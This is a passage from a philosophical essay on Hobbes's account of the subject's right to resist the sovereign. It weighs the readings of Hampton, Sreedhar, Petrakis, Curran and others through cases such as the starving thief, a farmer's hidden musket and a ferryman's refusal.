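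The sovereign can't be the final judge of whether a subject is in danger, because he could then abolish the liberty by announcing that nobody was, and Hobbes holds that not even a covenant can take it away. Sheridan accepts that subjects judge threats to their own persons, but replies that this is a much smaller question than whether the government is just or the country safe. People can usually tell whether someone is attacking them without a theory of good government.

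The subject also judges at her own risk. Hobbes says in chapter 27 that a man who acts on his private judgment should "stand or fall" by whether it was right, and he gives several examples of fears that don't excuse a crime, including the fear of ghosts. If the man with the barred door was wrong about the soldiers, he has broken the law and a court may punish him. If he was right, the sovereign may still punish him for whatever brought the soldiers to his house. Such private judgment doesn't limit what the sovereign may do, and since the man may not call on his neighbours to help, his mistakes don't involve many other people.

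I think this reply succeeds for individual resisters in a state that is working normally. It is less convincing if the sovereign threatens a whole town, because thousands of people may each have good reason to resist, and their resistance can be as dangerous as a rebellion even if nobody planned it.

It also doesn't cover Hobbes's rule that obedience lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect his subjects. To apply that rule, a subject has to judge whether the government still works, and on the narrow view he has given up judging public questions of that kind. In chapter 27, Hobbes blocks one abuse of the rule by saying that people who helped to destroy the power that protected them can't use its fall as an excuse. But this doesn't stop people who have done nothing against the sovereign from deciding too early that he has already fallen, and if enough of them then stop obeying him, he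 will fall.

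## The view that the liberties protect more than bare life

On the narrow view, the true liberties are only a lone person's freedom to struggle for his life. Other commentators think Hobbes lets subjects keep a wider right, which covers the things that make life bearable or even good. If they are correct, subjects may refuse to obey in many more cases, and it is harder to argue that the sovereign loses nothing by leaving them this right.

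### Living, and living well

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (Renascence Editions text), Hobbes says that people give up rights to secure both their lives and "the means of so preserving life as not to be weary of it". Later in the chapter, he says that a man can never abandon the right of defending "his life and means of living". A command might therefore violate this right without killing anyone, for example by taking away a man's livelihood.

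Hobbes goes further in chapter 15, where the rights he says everyone needs to keep when making peace include the government of one's own body, air, water, motion, "ways to go from place to place", and everything else without which a man cannot live, "or not live well". The equivalent list in *The Elements of Law* ends with the things necessary for life, so Hobbes seems to have widened the list by 1651.

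Someone can fail to live well without being weary of life. A man with a dull job and a damp house, for example, probably doesn't wish he were dead. Petrakis (2019), in *Punishment, Self-Defence, and Madness in Hobbes's Leviathan*, distinguishes two readings of the right of self-preservation along these lines. On the minimal reading, the right protects people from death and from suffering so severe and lasting that life is no longer worth living. On the quality-of-life reading, it also protects a decent standard of living.

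Other passages seem to favour the wider reading. In chapter 13, Hobbes says that people seek peace because they fear death and want the things needed for "commodious", or comfortable, living. In chapter 17, they set up a state to gain "a more contented life". In chapter 30, he says that the sovereign's duty to keep the people safe extends to the contentments they acquire by lawful work. Petrakis takes these passages from the Hobbes scholar Arash Abizadeh, who concludes that self-preservation in Hobbes means avoiding misery as well as death.

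These passages explain why people want a state, but they don't settle what a subject may refuse to do. When Hobbes addresses that question in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he mentions food, air, medicine and anything else without which a man "cannot live", but not living well. A sovereign could regulate everyone's home, diet and trade, and make life much less pleasant, without infringing the true liberties.

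### The starving thief

In chapter 27, *Of Crimes, Excuses, and Extenuations*, Hobbes says that a man is "totally excused" if he takes food by force or stealth in a great famine because he can't get it for money or from charity. The same is true of a man who snatches someone else's sword to defend his life. Hobbes excuses both because no law can oblige anyone to abandon his own preservation.

The right is wider here than in the case of the condemned man. The thief is in danger from hunger, not from an attacker, and he does more than refuse a command, since he takes property from a neighbour who has done him no harm. Hobbes's fifth law of nature, which requires people to accommodate themselves to others, suggests why the neighbour may have little ground for complaint. Everyone will do all he can to get what he needs to survive, so anyone who opposes this to keep things he doesn't need "is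 guilty of the war" that follows.

But the thief is excused only if he needs the food to stay alive and has no other way to get it. Stealing because he is tired of eating bread is still a crime.

Some of Hobbes's contemporaries thought that even this went too far. *Material necessity* (2013), a Pomona College seminar handout, sets the passage beside the opinion of the English judge Sir Matthew Hale. Hale feared that nobody's property would be safe if people in need could take it, because only the needy person can judge that need. This is the problem of private judgment again, but Hobbes's conditions make it manageable. A court can find out whether there was a famine and whether the man could have bought food, though it would find it much harder to decide whether he was living well.

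### Curran, Steinberger and Hallenbrook

Commentators who accept a wide right disagree about what happens when the sovereign violates it. In *Reclaiming the Rights of the Hobbesian Subject*, Curran (2007) argues that everyone carries an inalienable right to self-preservation into the commonwealth. She rejects the common opinion that Hobbes's subjects give up all their rights or keep them in name only. She calls the right to self-preservation an aggregate right, with other rights under it, and thinks it comes to be protected in the commonwealth, though not by duties that correspond to it directly.

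Part of Curran's evidence is historical. Royalists in the 1640s generally held that subjects had surrendered the right of self-defence along with all their other rights. Michael Hudson, a chaplain to Charles I, thought the duty to obey the magistrate outranked any obligation to defend oneself, so nobody could ever defend himself against the king. Curran compares what Hobbes and his contemporaries said about four political concepts, and finds him closer to the parliamentarians than to the royalists on at least two, equality and natural rights. This shows that Hobbes took a political risk when he let subjects defend themselves against their ruler. It is weaker evidence of how wide he thought the right was, because even the narrowest version would have offended Hudson.

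Meier (2018), in *Democratic Tendencies in Hobbes's Leviathan*, gives the inalienable rights a similar scope, including resistance to imprisonment and to threats to one's livelihood. But she describes them as liberties that the sovereign does not guarantee. One can therefore accept that the rights are broad and still doubt that anyone protects them.

Peter Steinberger concludes in *Hobbesian Resistance* (2002) that obligation lapses for an individual whom the sovereign leaves unprotected. On Curran's account, a person whose preservation is at stake keeps a right while remaining a subject. If his obligation lapses, he is no longer a subject and should recover the whole right of nature, including the liberty to strike first. Hobbes's rule that obedience lasts only as long as protection gives Steinberger's view some support. But the rule refers to the sovereign's power to protect "them", which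 could mean the subjects as a body, and a government that fails to save one man from robbers may still protect everyone else.

The starving thief also fits Curran's account better. In the state of nature, he would need no excuse for taking food, because there would be no property or law. Hobbes excuses him from a crime, which suggests that he is still a subject who must obey the law in everything else. Steinberger's conclusion is more convincing when the sovereign has gone outside the law to attack someone. Petrakis otherwise wants to narrow the right, but agrees that a ruler who arbitrarily persecutes some of his subjects puts them back in the state of nature, where they may do whatever they judge necessary.

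Christopher Hallenbrook concludes that commodious living sets a limit on sovereignty, and that a ruler who breaches this limit stops being sovereign. That is more serious for the ruler than Steinberger's case, in which the failure ends one person's obligation.

Hobbes says that the sovereign has a duty to provide more than bare survival, but in chapter 30 he makes the sovereign answerable for this duty to God alone. In chapter 18, he answers the complaint that subjects of an unlimited power live miserably by saying that human life always has some inconvenience, and that the worst a government can do to the people in general hardly compares with civil war. He could not have dismissed the complaint this way if discomfort ended sovereignty. If a ruler let the whole country starve, however, his subjects could appeal to the rule about protection without claiming a right to commodious living.

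Another problem is who decides that life has become too uncomfortable. Petrakis objects that the quality-of-life reading puts each subject's judgment above the sovereign's on the kind of question that people set up a sovereign to settle. Meier, who is more sympathetic to individual rights, argues similarly that any authority with the power to correct the sovereign would itself have to decide what is right, and people would then disagree about who should correct that authority.

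So the wide right is more plausible as an account of what people need to keep than as a test that governments must pass. Even with this restriction, Hobbes lets subjects resist wounds and imprisonment, which people often survive.

### Whether wounds and prison matter only because they kill

Defenders of a narrow right can answer with Martinich's point that in the seventeenth century, wounds and prison often killed people. Petrakis adds two descriptions of English punishments from Sreedhar's book. In one, a court orders a convicted vagabond to be whipped and burned through the gristle of his right ear with a hot iron. In the other, imprisoned debtors lie in filthy straw, with hardly any food or clothing, and long for death. A man who fought to stay out of such a prison was fighting for his life, or at least for a life he could bear.

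Petrakis concludes that Hobbes extended the right to cover wounds and imprisonment because of conditions that no longer hold everywhere. He proposes limiting it to its purpose, so that a criminal may resist a punishment only if it carries a reasonable risk of death or extreme suffering. The right would then exclude most punishments in a state without execution or torture. He counts lasting mental agony as extreme suffering, which lets him keep the liberties to refuse a dishonourable task or testimony against close relatives.

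Petrakis has practical reasons for narrowing the right. Many people will at some time break a law that carries a possible prison sentence, such as a speeding law. If they may then fight the police, a small offence can lead to violence that hurts bystanders. He also thinks that people in the state of nature would foresee this and refuse the covenant, since they would expect to be at war with a ruler much stronger than their old enemies. This worry seems exaggerated, because the right is a liberty that nobody has to use. An offender facing a week in jail can accept the sentence.

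Hobbes's own reasons for the exemption only partly match this account. He gives two in chapter 14, and neither mentions disease or filthy straw. One is that a man under attack can't tell whether his attackers intend to kill him. This does treat wounds and chains as dangerous because they may lead to death, but it has less force where officers wear uniforms and a court has announced the sentence. The other is that a man gains nothing by letting others wound or imprison him, though he does gain by letting them do it to someone else. Hobbes presumably means that I am safer when the state locks up a thief, but not when it locks me up. This reason would apply even if prisons were safe.

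Sreedhar also holds that wounds and imprisonment matter apart from the risk of death. According to Petrakis, Sreedhar argues that nobody can reasonably expect people to accept great pain or lifelong disfigurement, and that freedom from chains and bars is essential to "even a minimally acceptable, if not a good, life". She doesn't think a low quality of life alone justifies resistance, and she excludes fines unless paying them would threaten a person's self-preservation.

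Petrakis replies that Sreedhar's claim about chains and bars depends on the quality-of-life reading. A short stay in a decent prison is unpleasant, but many people go on to live lives they consider acceptable. His objection has some force against Sreedhar's wording but less against Hobbes's, because the list in chapter 15 includes motion and ways to go from place to place, which prisoners lose even in a decent prison.

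### A long sentence in a safe prison

Suppose a court sentences a woman to twenty years for armed robbery. Her country has no death penalty and no torture. The prison is clean, the doctors are good, and the guards stop inmates from hurting one another. Officers come to take her there.

On Petrakis's proposal, she has no right to resist them. He thinks submitting even to a life sentence is more rational than fighting armed officers, as long as prison conditions are not as bad as death, and she will one day be free. Her right would return if the prison kept her in solitary confinement until she would rather have died. Petrakis leaves open how many real prisons are that bad. Most criminals don't fight arrest or try to break out, which he takes as some evidence that prisons are not that bad. The evidence is weak, since the criminals may only be afraid of the guards.

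His comparison of risks also works better for fighting than for escape. If a guard leaves a gate open, the woman can walk out at little risk to herself, and self-preservation gives her no reason to stay. Petrakis would have to say that she must stay because she owes general obedience to the law.

On the broad reading, the robber may struggle with the officers and may also walk through the gate, because prison is one of the evils that people gave up their rights to avoid, and few would say that she could live well during twenty years in a cell. The other broad accounts give weaker support for her resistance. It isn't clear that her obligation has lapsed in Steinberger's sense, because the state still protects her from violence. Her loss of comfort also can't show that the sovereign has breached Hallenbrook's limit, because imprisoning anyone would then be enough to bring down a government.

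Hobbes's rule that captives may escape does not settle the matter in the robber's favour, because it concerns people whom an enemy has captured and not trusted with their liberty. *Hobbesian Slavery* traces this doctrine through all three of Hobbes's major political works, and quotes his statement in *Leviathan* that slaves have "no obligation at all" and may justly kill their master. The robber, however, had already covenanted with her fellow citizens and authorised the law under which the court sentenced her. If locking her up cancelled all her obligations, a state would make an enemy of every convict it imprisoned.

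A better argument for Sreedhar's view starts from what the state needs. Hobbes says at the start of chapter 15 that the law of nature obliges people to transfer "such rights as, being retained, hinder the peace of mankind". Petrakis rejects Sreedhar's principle of necessity because he thinks Hobbes mentions the sovereign's needs only to reassure readers that the right is harmless. The passage from chapter 15 suggests otherwise, since it makes the needs of peace the measure of what people must give up. A state with armed guards, locks and cameras does not need convicts to promise not to resist.

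On this argument, the woman keeps her right to resist prison even if the prison is safe, and nobody has to decide how good a life she is entitled to. The argument also suggests a limit that Hobbes doesn't draw. People who wanted peace would have reason to give up a right to kill guards to avoid a sentence that threatens neither life nor health, because that right would endanger peace much more than a right to pull away from the guards or slip out through an open gate. A state can cope with prisoners who escape in those ways, and it commits no injustice by catching them again.

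## Hampton's view that retained self-defence makes the sovereign a dismissible agent

In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), the American philosopher Jean Hampton used Hobbes's own case for absolutism to argue that people who keep the right to preserve themselves can't create an absolute sovereign. The sovereign would lose very little if subjects kept only the liberty to pull away from a guard or slip out of an open gate, but Hampton thought he loses much more.

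### The regress argument for absolute power

Commentators call this case the regress argument. Hobbes gives a short version in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, where he attacks the doctrine that the sovereign is subject to the civil laws. He argues that anyone who sets the laws above the sovereign also sets a judge above him, with power to punish him, and that this judge is the real sovereign. Limiting the new sovereign would require a third to punish the second, "and so continually without end".

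Suppose the people of a country let their king collect taxes, but only up to a tenth of anyone's income. The king then starts charging merchants to use the roads. He calls the charge a fee, but the merchants call it a tax. If the king decides who is right, the limit doesn't bind him. If a court decides, and can enforce its decision, then the king answers to the court. But the court might favour the merchants, so perhaps someone should oversee the court. Eventually there has to be a person or assembly whose decision is final, and for Hobbes that is the sovereign. Without one, people who care enough about the dispute will fight over it.

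*The Rule of Law* raises the objection that the ultimate authority could be a constitution or a set of laws, as the legal philosophers Hans Kelsen and H. L. A. Hart argued. Hobbes answers in chapter 26 that all laws need interpretation, so whoever interprets the constitution would have the final say.

*Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that a complex system such as the United States may escape the regress if definite rules govern it, and adds that the power to enforce must follow the power to decide. A court might then have final authority over taxes and a legislature over war. Hobbes would presumably object that this doesn't settle which of them decides about a tax to pay for a war.

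### How Hampton turns the regress against Hobbes

In the chapter *The failure of Hobbes's social contract argument*, Hampton considers whether Hobbes's conclusion follows from his premises, which she doesn't dispute.

1. Subjects keep the right to preserve themselves when they set up a sovereign.
2. Whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means.
3. Each person judges which means she needs to preserve herself.
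4. Obeying a command may make her safer or put her in danger, so she also judges whether to obey it.
5. Each subject therefore obeys only while she judges that obedience is safe.
6. So the sovereign's judgment isn't final, and the regress returns.

By Hobbes's own standard, these people have no sovereign. They are still in the condition where each person is, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words, "judge, jury and executioner in her own case". Hampton concludes, in a sentence Martinich quotes, that the problem "renders the entire Hobbesian justification for absolute sovereignty invalid".

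Hampton's chapter opens with a similar complaint from Richard Cumberland, a seventeenth-century critic, who remarked that Hobbes offers gifts to kings with one hand and stabs them with the other. Sheridan cites a more recent commentator, Thomas Schrock, who thinks the right to resist "precipitates a crisis" in Hobbes's theory.

Martinich agrees that Hobbes's principles imply a right to rebel but objects to the word "invalid". In logic, an argument is invalid if its premises could all be true while its conclusion is false. Contradictory premises can't all be true, so an argument from them is valid, though it gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion. The objection is technical, but it affects how to respond to the problem. Hampton keeps the premises and gives up absolutism, but someone who wants to save absolutism can weaken the principle about means, as Martinich does.

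### Alienation and agency

Hampton calls the agreement that Hobbes wanted an "alienation contract". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this as a contract in which people give up to a sovereign both their self-defence and their right to settle their own disputes. This definition requires more than Hobbes does, since he says that nobody can give up self-defence. He could therefore reply that his covenant was never an alienation contract in this sense. Hampton would then have to show that the rights Hobbes does require people to transfer, above all the right to govern oneself, can't be transferred without self-defence.

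Her alternative is an agency contract, in which people lend power to a ruler who serves them and whom they may dismiss. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (1993), a chapter by her critic Jody Kraus, compares alienation to the relation between slave and master, and agency to the relation between a principal and his agent. For example, a homeowner can tell an estate agent what price to accept, and can replace him if he does the job badly.

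The comparison with slavery doesn't match Hobbes's use of the word, since his slaves owe no obedience. His subjects are closer to what he calls servants, who have promised obedience and whose master trusts them with their bodily freedom.

Agency in Hampton's sense also differs from authorisation. A homeowner who has authorised a sale can still sack the agent, but Pomona College's *Hobbes's Social Contract* points out that a subject has also given up the right to govern himself. Sheridan adds that Hobbes's comparison with the theatre is misleading here, because a playwright writes the actor's lines, whereas the sovereign decides for himself what his subjects' interests require.

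Hampton thinks that Hobbes could fall back on an agency view of the sovereign, which she reconstructs from passages that other readers had neglected. On this view, people can leave the state of nature without an absolute ruler, by setting up one with limited authority. Hobbes's rule that obedience lasts only as long as protection seems to fit this view well, because subjects then owe obedience in return for the ruler's protection.

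### An order to hand in weapons

Suppose the sovereign fears a civil war and orders everyone to hand in all weapons. Anna keeps a musket on a farm two days' ride from the nearest soldiers. Nobody is threatening her now, but she expects bandits to learn that the farms are unarmed, and thinks she will probably be dead within a year. She could bury the musket in the orchard, where nobody would find it.

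If Anna has alienated the right to govern herself, she must hand in the musket. She gave up her own judgment about what keeps the country safe, and that includes whether farmers should have muskets. She may think the order is foolish, and may ask the sovereign to station soldiers nearby. If bandits do come, she may fight them with a pitchfork or anything else within reach. But burying the musket would break her covenant with the other subjects.

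If the sovereign is her agent, Anna may bury the musket. She has kept the right to preserve herself, she judges that she needs the musket to do so, and she has lent the sovereign her obedience only for her own safety. But she doesn't have to refuse the order. She may decide that the sovereign knows more about bandits than she does, or that a country with fewer guns would be safer even for her. Such reasons settle what she should do because she finds them convincing, whereas on the alienation view the order settles it even if she doesn't.

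The two accounts often support the same action for different reasons. If soldiers were searching the farms and hanging anyone who hid a weapon, Anna would probably hand in the musket on either account. If the sovereign's army had already collapsed, she could keep it on either account, because he could no longer protect anyone. The accounts differ when the sovereign can still protect people and Anna can disobey him safely.

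Hobbes would worry that Anna's neighbour, on hearing that she has kept her musket, will keep his too, partly because he no longer trusts her. The sovereign would then hear that a whole valley is armed and send troops, which would convince the farmers that they were right to keep their weapons. Although nobody wants a war, each person's judgment about safety would make the others less safe.

### Whether the right to the means survives the covenant

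In *De Cive*, Hobbes explains the right of nature by arguing that a right to preserve oneself would be useless without a right to the necessary means. But in chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, he uses the same principle on the sovereign's behalf. The state exists for everyone's peace and defence, so whoever has the right to pursue that end has the right to judge the means. This gives the sovereign a claim to Anna's musket as well.

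The principle alone doesn't settle the choice between them, because a right to an end includes a right only to those means that a person hasn't already given up. A tenant has a right to keep warm, but she gave up any right to burn the landlord's floorboards for heat when she signed the lease. Martinich's argument against a right to rebel works the same way.

In an emergency, a person regains the right to use some means of self-preservation, as the starving thief does, but only when there is no other way to stay alive. Anna could ask for soldiers or move to a town before the bandits come, so her case is weaker than the thief's.

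Martinich suggests a reply that Hampton could make. If subjects may resist wounds and imprisonment because these often lead to death, then Hobbes already seems to let people guard against dangers that are still some way off. This supports Hampton less than it might, because a man who fights his jailer is resisting force used on him now, which the restriction to immediate danger allows, whereas Anna is resisting a policy because of what other people may do next winter.

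### Whether resisting means judging everything

Hampton's argument also requires that a person who keeps the right to defend herself stays the judge of everything that affects her safety. Hobbes says this about the state of nature. His reason in *De Cive* is that we are equal by nature, so if someone else claimed to judge my danger, I could claim to judge his. This reason no longer applies once people have agreed on a common judge. Anna can consistently say both that she will fight anyone who attacks her and that the sovereign decides who may own a musket.

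A stronger version of Hampton's argument relies on Hobbes's account of human motives. According to Kraus's summary, she derives the inalienable right from Hobbes's psychology as well as his ethics. If people care most about staying alive, Anna will go on judging what is safe for her, whatever she has promised. Her promise to follow someone else's judgment to her death would then be as unreliable as a condemned man's promise to stand still.

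Hobbes can accept most of this. He expects people to keep calculating what is safest for them, which is why he gives the sovereign the power to punish. The threat of hanging gives Anna a reason to obey the order even if it doesn't change her opinion of it. The sovereign only needs to be strong enough that she will usually find it safer to obey.

The regress also returns less easily than Hampton supposes. It starts when one judge can overrule another, but Anna can't overrule the sovereign. She can only ignore him, and her neighbours have no duty to follow her. Similarly, a football player who walks off the pitch in protest doesn't become the referee. The referee's decision is still final, though the match can't continue if everybody walks off.

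### Withdrawing obedience and dismissing a ruler

That possibility matters because Hampton thinks that subjects can *dismiss* the sovereign, not just leave him. When a company dismisses its lawyer, he loses the authority to act for it, even if he thinks the decision is a mistake. A subject who stops obeying doesn't remove the sovereign's authority in this way, since he may still command everyone else and put her to death.

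Hobbes denies that subjects have any power to dismiss their sovereign. In chapter 18, he says that they cannot abandon their monarch without his permission, because each has covenanted with every other to accept his actions. If a single person objects, the rest would wrong that person by removing the monarch. In *De Cive*, he adds that subjects have an obligation to the ruler himself, so even a unanimous people could not rightfully depose him.

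Hobbes nevertheless expects bad rulers to fall. Chapter 31 lists rebellion as the natural punishment for the negligent government of princes, just as disease is for intemperance. Rebellion is therefore a predictable effect of bad government, but this doesn't give subjects a right to rebel. The next item on the list is slaughter, which follows rebellion, so Hobbes is hardly recommending rebellion.

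Hampton's best reply is that the sovereign has no strength apart from his subjects' obedience. If enough soldiers go home and enough people stop paying taxes, he can no longer protect anyone, and by Hobbes's own rule his subjects' obligation to obey ends. Similarly, no depositor has the right to close a bank, but the bank will close if all of them withdraw their money.

The power to bring down a ruler doesn't amount to a right to dismiss him. Unlike depositors, who are entitled to withdraw their money, Hobbes's subjects aren't entitled to withdraw their obedience from a ruler who can still protect them. Those who start the ruler's collapse act unjustly, while those who give up on him after he has lost his power do not. If he were their agent, those who start the collapse could also be innocent, as long as they thought he served them badly.

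Hampton's argument is more successful against Hobbes's rule that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them. Subjects have to judge for themselves whether that protection has ended, because a ruler who has lost control of the country may well deny it. This is much less than a right to reject any order that seems dangerous, but it means Hobbes can't make the sovereign's judgment final on everything.

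### Short-sighted people and the agency contract

Even if Hobbes's premises make the sovereign the people's agent, this arrangement may not give them a stable government. Zenzinger, in his review of *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition*, argues that the arrangement inherits a problem from Hampton's explanation of the state of nature.

Hampton models conflict in the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each of two people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual conflict. People who meet repeatedly can often do better by cooperating, since a partner can repay good or bad treatment later. Hampton argues that people in the state of nature still don't cooperate because many of them are short-sighted. Some don't see the long-term benefits, while others see them but hardly care about the future. The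 rest are prudent, but they can't be sure whom they are dealing with, so they protect themselves by not cooperating either.

Zenzinger asks how such people could set up a ruler. Hampton suggests they could vote in several rounds. Each person votes for himself at first and later switches to whoever seems likely to win, because almost any ruler is better than none. But switching takes foresight, so the short-sighted would probably keep voting for themselves. The ruler also needs police, and although everyone wants dangerous criminals in jail, they would all rather somebody else caught them. So the prudent would have to create the state and force the others to join.

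Whether they could do this depends on how many of them there are. Zenzinger gives a prudent person a payoff of 3 if both sides cooperate and 1 if neither does. He assumes that a prudent partner cooperates only after recognising her as prudent, and calculates what share of the population has to be prudent before she does as well by cooperating as by not cooperating. The share is 60 per cent if recognition succeeds half the time, and 50 per cent if it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. So when prudent people can recognise one another easily, widespread conflict requires most people to be short-sighted, and the prudent minority may then be too weak to control everyone else.

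His calculation double-counts partners who are short-sighted and also fail to recognise her, so some of his probabilities add up to more than one. Correcting this mistake reduces the two shares to 50 per cent and about 42 per cent. That makes the problem worse for Hampton, because there are even fewer prudent people to set up a ruler where people need one.

Zenzinger says only briefly that the agency contract doesn't avoid this problem, but the reason is clear. Under such a contract, every subject has to judge whether the ruler is still worth keeping, and short-sighted people are especially bad at that. They might stop paying taxes after one poor harvest. Prudent people would expect this and might start hiding weapons before the government collapsed. Regular elections would help, since people could change their ruler without each deciding separately when to stop obeying him, though the losers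 would still have to accept the result.

None of this favours alienation, because short-sighted people would break an alienation contract too. Zenzinger thinks Hobbes faces the same dilemma, since only people who don't need a sovereign can keep an agreement to set one up.

Kraus (1994) reaches a similarly negative verdict in *The Limits of Hobbesian Contractarianism*, arguing that Hampton and two other philosophers, Gregory Kavka and David Gauthier, fail to answer modern political and moral questions with Hobbes's methods. One reason is the problem of collective action, which arises when what is rational for each person is bad for the group. For example, all of a ruler's subjects might be better off without him, but each would be safer staying at home while the others fought his guards. So they might take a long time to dismiss a bad agent.

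Kraus's other reason is that an imaginary agreement doesn't obviously bind anyone. Even if rational people in the state of nature would have hired a ruler on Hampton's terms, Anna never did. In *The ties that bind* (Times Higher Education, 1995), Jyotirmaya Sharma quotes Kraus's complaint that the Hobbesian contract has to produce moral conclusions from "virtually no normative assumptions at all". Sharma blames the modern use of game theory rather than Hobbes, while Oberdiek (1994), in his review of the book, finds Kraus's case convincing. The objection counts against using the agency contract to justify governments today. It doesn't affect Hampton's claim that Hobbes's argument for absolutism is inconsistent, which doesn't depend on anyone accepting the contract.

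### Mansell on the attempts to rescue Hobbes

Mansell (2023), in *Hobbesian resistance and the law of nature*, also thinks the inconsistency is real. He argues that Hobbes places the sovereign's judgment above the individual's while keeping principles from the older natural law tradition, and that this makes Hobbes's account of resistance irreconcilable with his account of sovereignty.

Mansell rejects two ways of rescuing Hobbes. One is to say that subjects transfer some rights and keep others "quarantined". This seems to work for a condemned man, who needs no opinion about the laws or the state of the country to know that the hangman is about to kill him. It also works for Anna, as long as her right covers fighting bandits but not hiding muskets. But it doesn't work for the rule about protection, which requires subjects to form an opinion about the state of the country.

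The other is to say that Hobbes ultimately defends the institution of law and not each of the sovereign's commands. Anna could then bury her musket and claim to respect the law, since she obeys every other order. Her neighbour could withhold his taxes and claim the same. Hobbes would be right to reject this, because each of them would be choosing which laws to follow. Mansell's conclusion is therefore too strong as a judgment on every right to resist, but he and Hampton are right that Hobbes cannot stop subjects from judging for themselves whether the sovereign protects them.

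## Sreedhar's view that an unlimited sovereign is owed only limited obedience

In *Hobbes on Resistance* (2010), Susanne Sreedhar thinks that Hobbes could consistently call a sovereign absolute even if subjects may refuse some commands. Hampton agrees that they may refuse some commands, but thinks that people can't authorise an absolute sovereign and also keep a right to resist him. Her argument depends on an assumption Sreedhar rejects, that a sovereign's authority extends only as far as his subjects' duty to obey, so every command they may refuse makes him less absolute.

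### Commanding with impunity

In a sentence that Martinich quotes, Sreedhar says that Hobbes's sovereign is absolute "in that he can command with impunity". The sovereign has this impunity by right, unlike a robber who is never caught. Hobbes concludes in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* that no subject can justly punish the sovereign, since his subjects have authorised everything he does.

This doesn't settle whether someone given an order has a duty to obey it. Suppose a shop owner may dismiss her staff at any time and for any reason. She tells a clerk to work on Sunday, which he never agreed to do. He may stay at home, and she may dismiss him for it. His freedom to refuse doesn't limit her freedom to dismiss him, and neither has broken a promise.

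Hobbes describes a much grimmer relationship of the same kind in chapter 21. Pomona College treats the passage as the basis for his claim that a sovereign can put an innocent subject to death without injustice. His example is Jephthah, a biblical ruler who sacrificed his daughter to keep a vow. Hobbes says that a sovereign "never wanteth right to any thing", except that as God's subject he must observe the laws of nature. Hobbes doesn't discuss what would have happened if the daughter had run away. On his principles, she would have done her father no injustice, since nobody can promise to submit to being killed. Her father would still have had the right to order the sacrifice, and he could have sent men to bring her back.

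If the sovereign's right to command were a claim-right to obedience, every permitted refusal would reduce it. Sreedhar's position therefore depends on treating both the sovereign's and the subjects' rights as liberties. She calls the subject's liberties "permission rights", meaning that a person does nothing wrong by using one and has no duty to refrain. Martinich thinks she could have said more simply that a liberty is whatever breaks no law. This definition fits everyday liberty, which exists where the law is silent, but it fits less well with the true liberties, which Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2024* (2024) describes as cases where subjects keep a liberty-right to ignore the law.

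A drawback of Sreedhar's reading is that the sovereign, though he may do anything and answers to nobody, cannot create whatever duties he likes. Wagner (2019) points out in *Laws Living and Armed* that Hobbes defines law as a command addressed to someone "formerly obliged to obey". If Jephthah had ordered his daughter to kill herself, she would have had no earlier obligation to obey, so by this definition the order would not have been a law for her. Hampton could call this inability to create certain duties a limit on the sovereign's authority. Hobbes would probably disagree, since *De Cive* requires only enough obedience to keep the right to command from being useless.

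Wagner also thinks that the sovereign's authority is absolute while his subjects' obligations are qualified, but she adds that subjects must support absolute sovereignty, even against a sovereign who tries to give part of it up. If a king signed away control of his army to please a rival, for example, his subjects might have to disobey him to protect the sovereign's power.

### Commands that exclude some reasons

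Separating the sovereign's right from the subject's duty answers part of Hampton's argument, but not her claim that people who may refuse dangerous orders will end up judging every order for themselves. Sreedhar uses an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz to show how subjects can keep some of their judgment and give up the rest.

Most reasons count for or against doing something, as rain counts against having a picnic. Raz thought there are also reasons about which other reasons to act on. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines one kind, the exclusionary reason, as "a reason not to act for certain reasons". For Raz, a command from a legitimate authority gives the subject both a reason to do what it requires and an exclusionary reason. In a passage Venezia quotes in *Lloyd's Orthodoxy*, Raz says the command should replace "some" of the subject's other reasons, so others may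 still count.

Suppose the sovereign orders a ferryman to carry a load of grain across a river tonight. The ferryman has two reasons to refuse. He would lose a night's fares, and the river is so high that he would probably drown. Without the order, he could consider both. The order excludes the lost fares as a reason to refuse, however much money is at stake. It doesn't exclude the danger of drowning, because he never gave up the right to act on a reason of that kind. He may therefore refuse, unless the state would fall without the grain. The sovereign may still hang him for refusing, and neither will have wronged the other.

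A request or a threat would affect the ferryman differently. He could weigh a friend's request to carry the grain, or a robber's threat to burn his boat, against the fares. As Moore explains, Raz thought that requests and threats add reasons but leave people free to weigh them against their other reasons. If the sovereign's orders were only threats, the ferryman would go back to weighing every order, which is roughly how Hampton describes the subject's position.

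On Sreedhar's account, a subject has to judge only whether an order gives him a reason to disobey of the kind he has kept the right to act on. Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator to settle the boundary between their farms. They can't ignore his ruling just because they think he got the boundary wrong. But if he also orders one of them to jump down a well, that neighbour can see that they never gave him the power to order this, without reopening the boundary question. *Hobbesian Political Authority and the Right of Resistance* (1994), an earlier dissertation that also builds on Raz, similarly argues that political authority can be limited in scope and still be absolute.

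How well this answers Hampton depends on which reasons subjects keep. Anna, the farmer who expects bandits to kill her within a year, wants to bury her musket to save her own life. If subjects may still act on every reason of self-preservation when the sovereign commands otherwise, she may bury it, and Hampton's argument succeeds. If they may act only on immediate danger, she must hand the musket in. Raz's idea shows that a command can exclude some reasons and leave others, but Sreedhar has to find in Hobbes which reasons it excludes.

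### Why danger to life is not the only ground for refusal

On what Sreedhar calls the standard interpretation, only the threat of death releases a subject from obedience, and wounds and imprisonment do so only because they may lead to death. She rejects this because people can accept wounds or prison without being in danger of death. She also observes in *Hobbes's right of self-defense* that Hobbes never precisely defines the right of self-defense, so readers have to infer it from his examples.

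Several of those examples support Sreedhar's view. In *De Cive*, a son may refuse an order to execute his father because he might prefer death to living in disgrace. Nobody is attacking the son, and he would be safer if he obeyed. Much the same is true of someone who refuses a dishonourable task. On the standard interpretation, these people ought to obey, since refusing puts their lives at risk.

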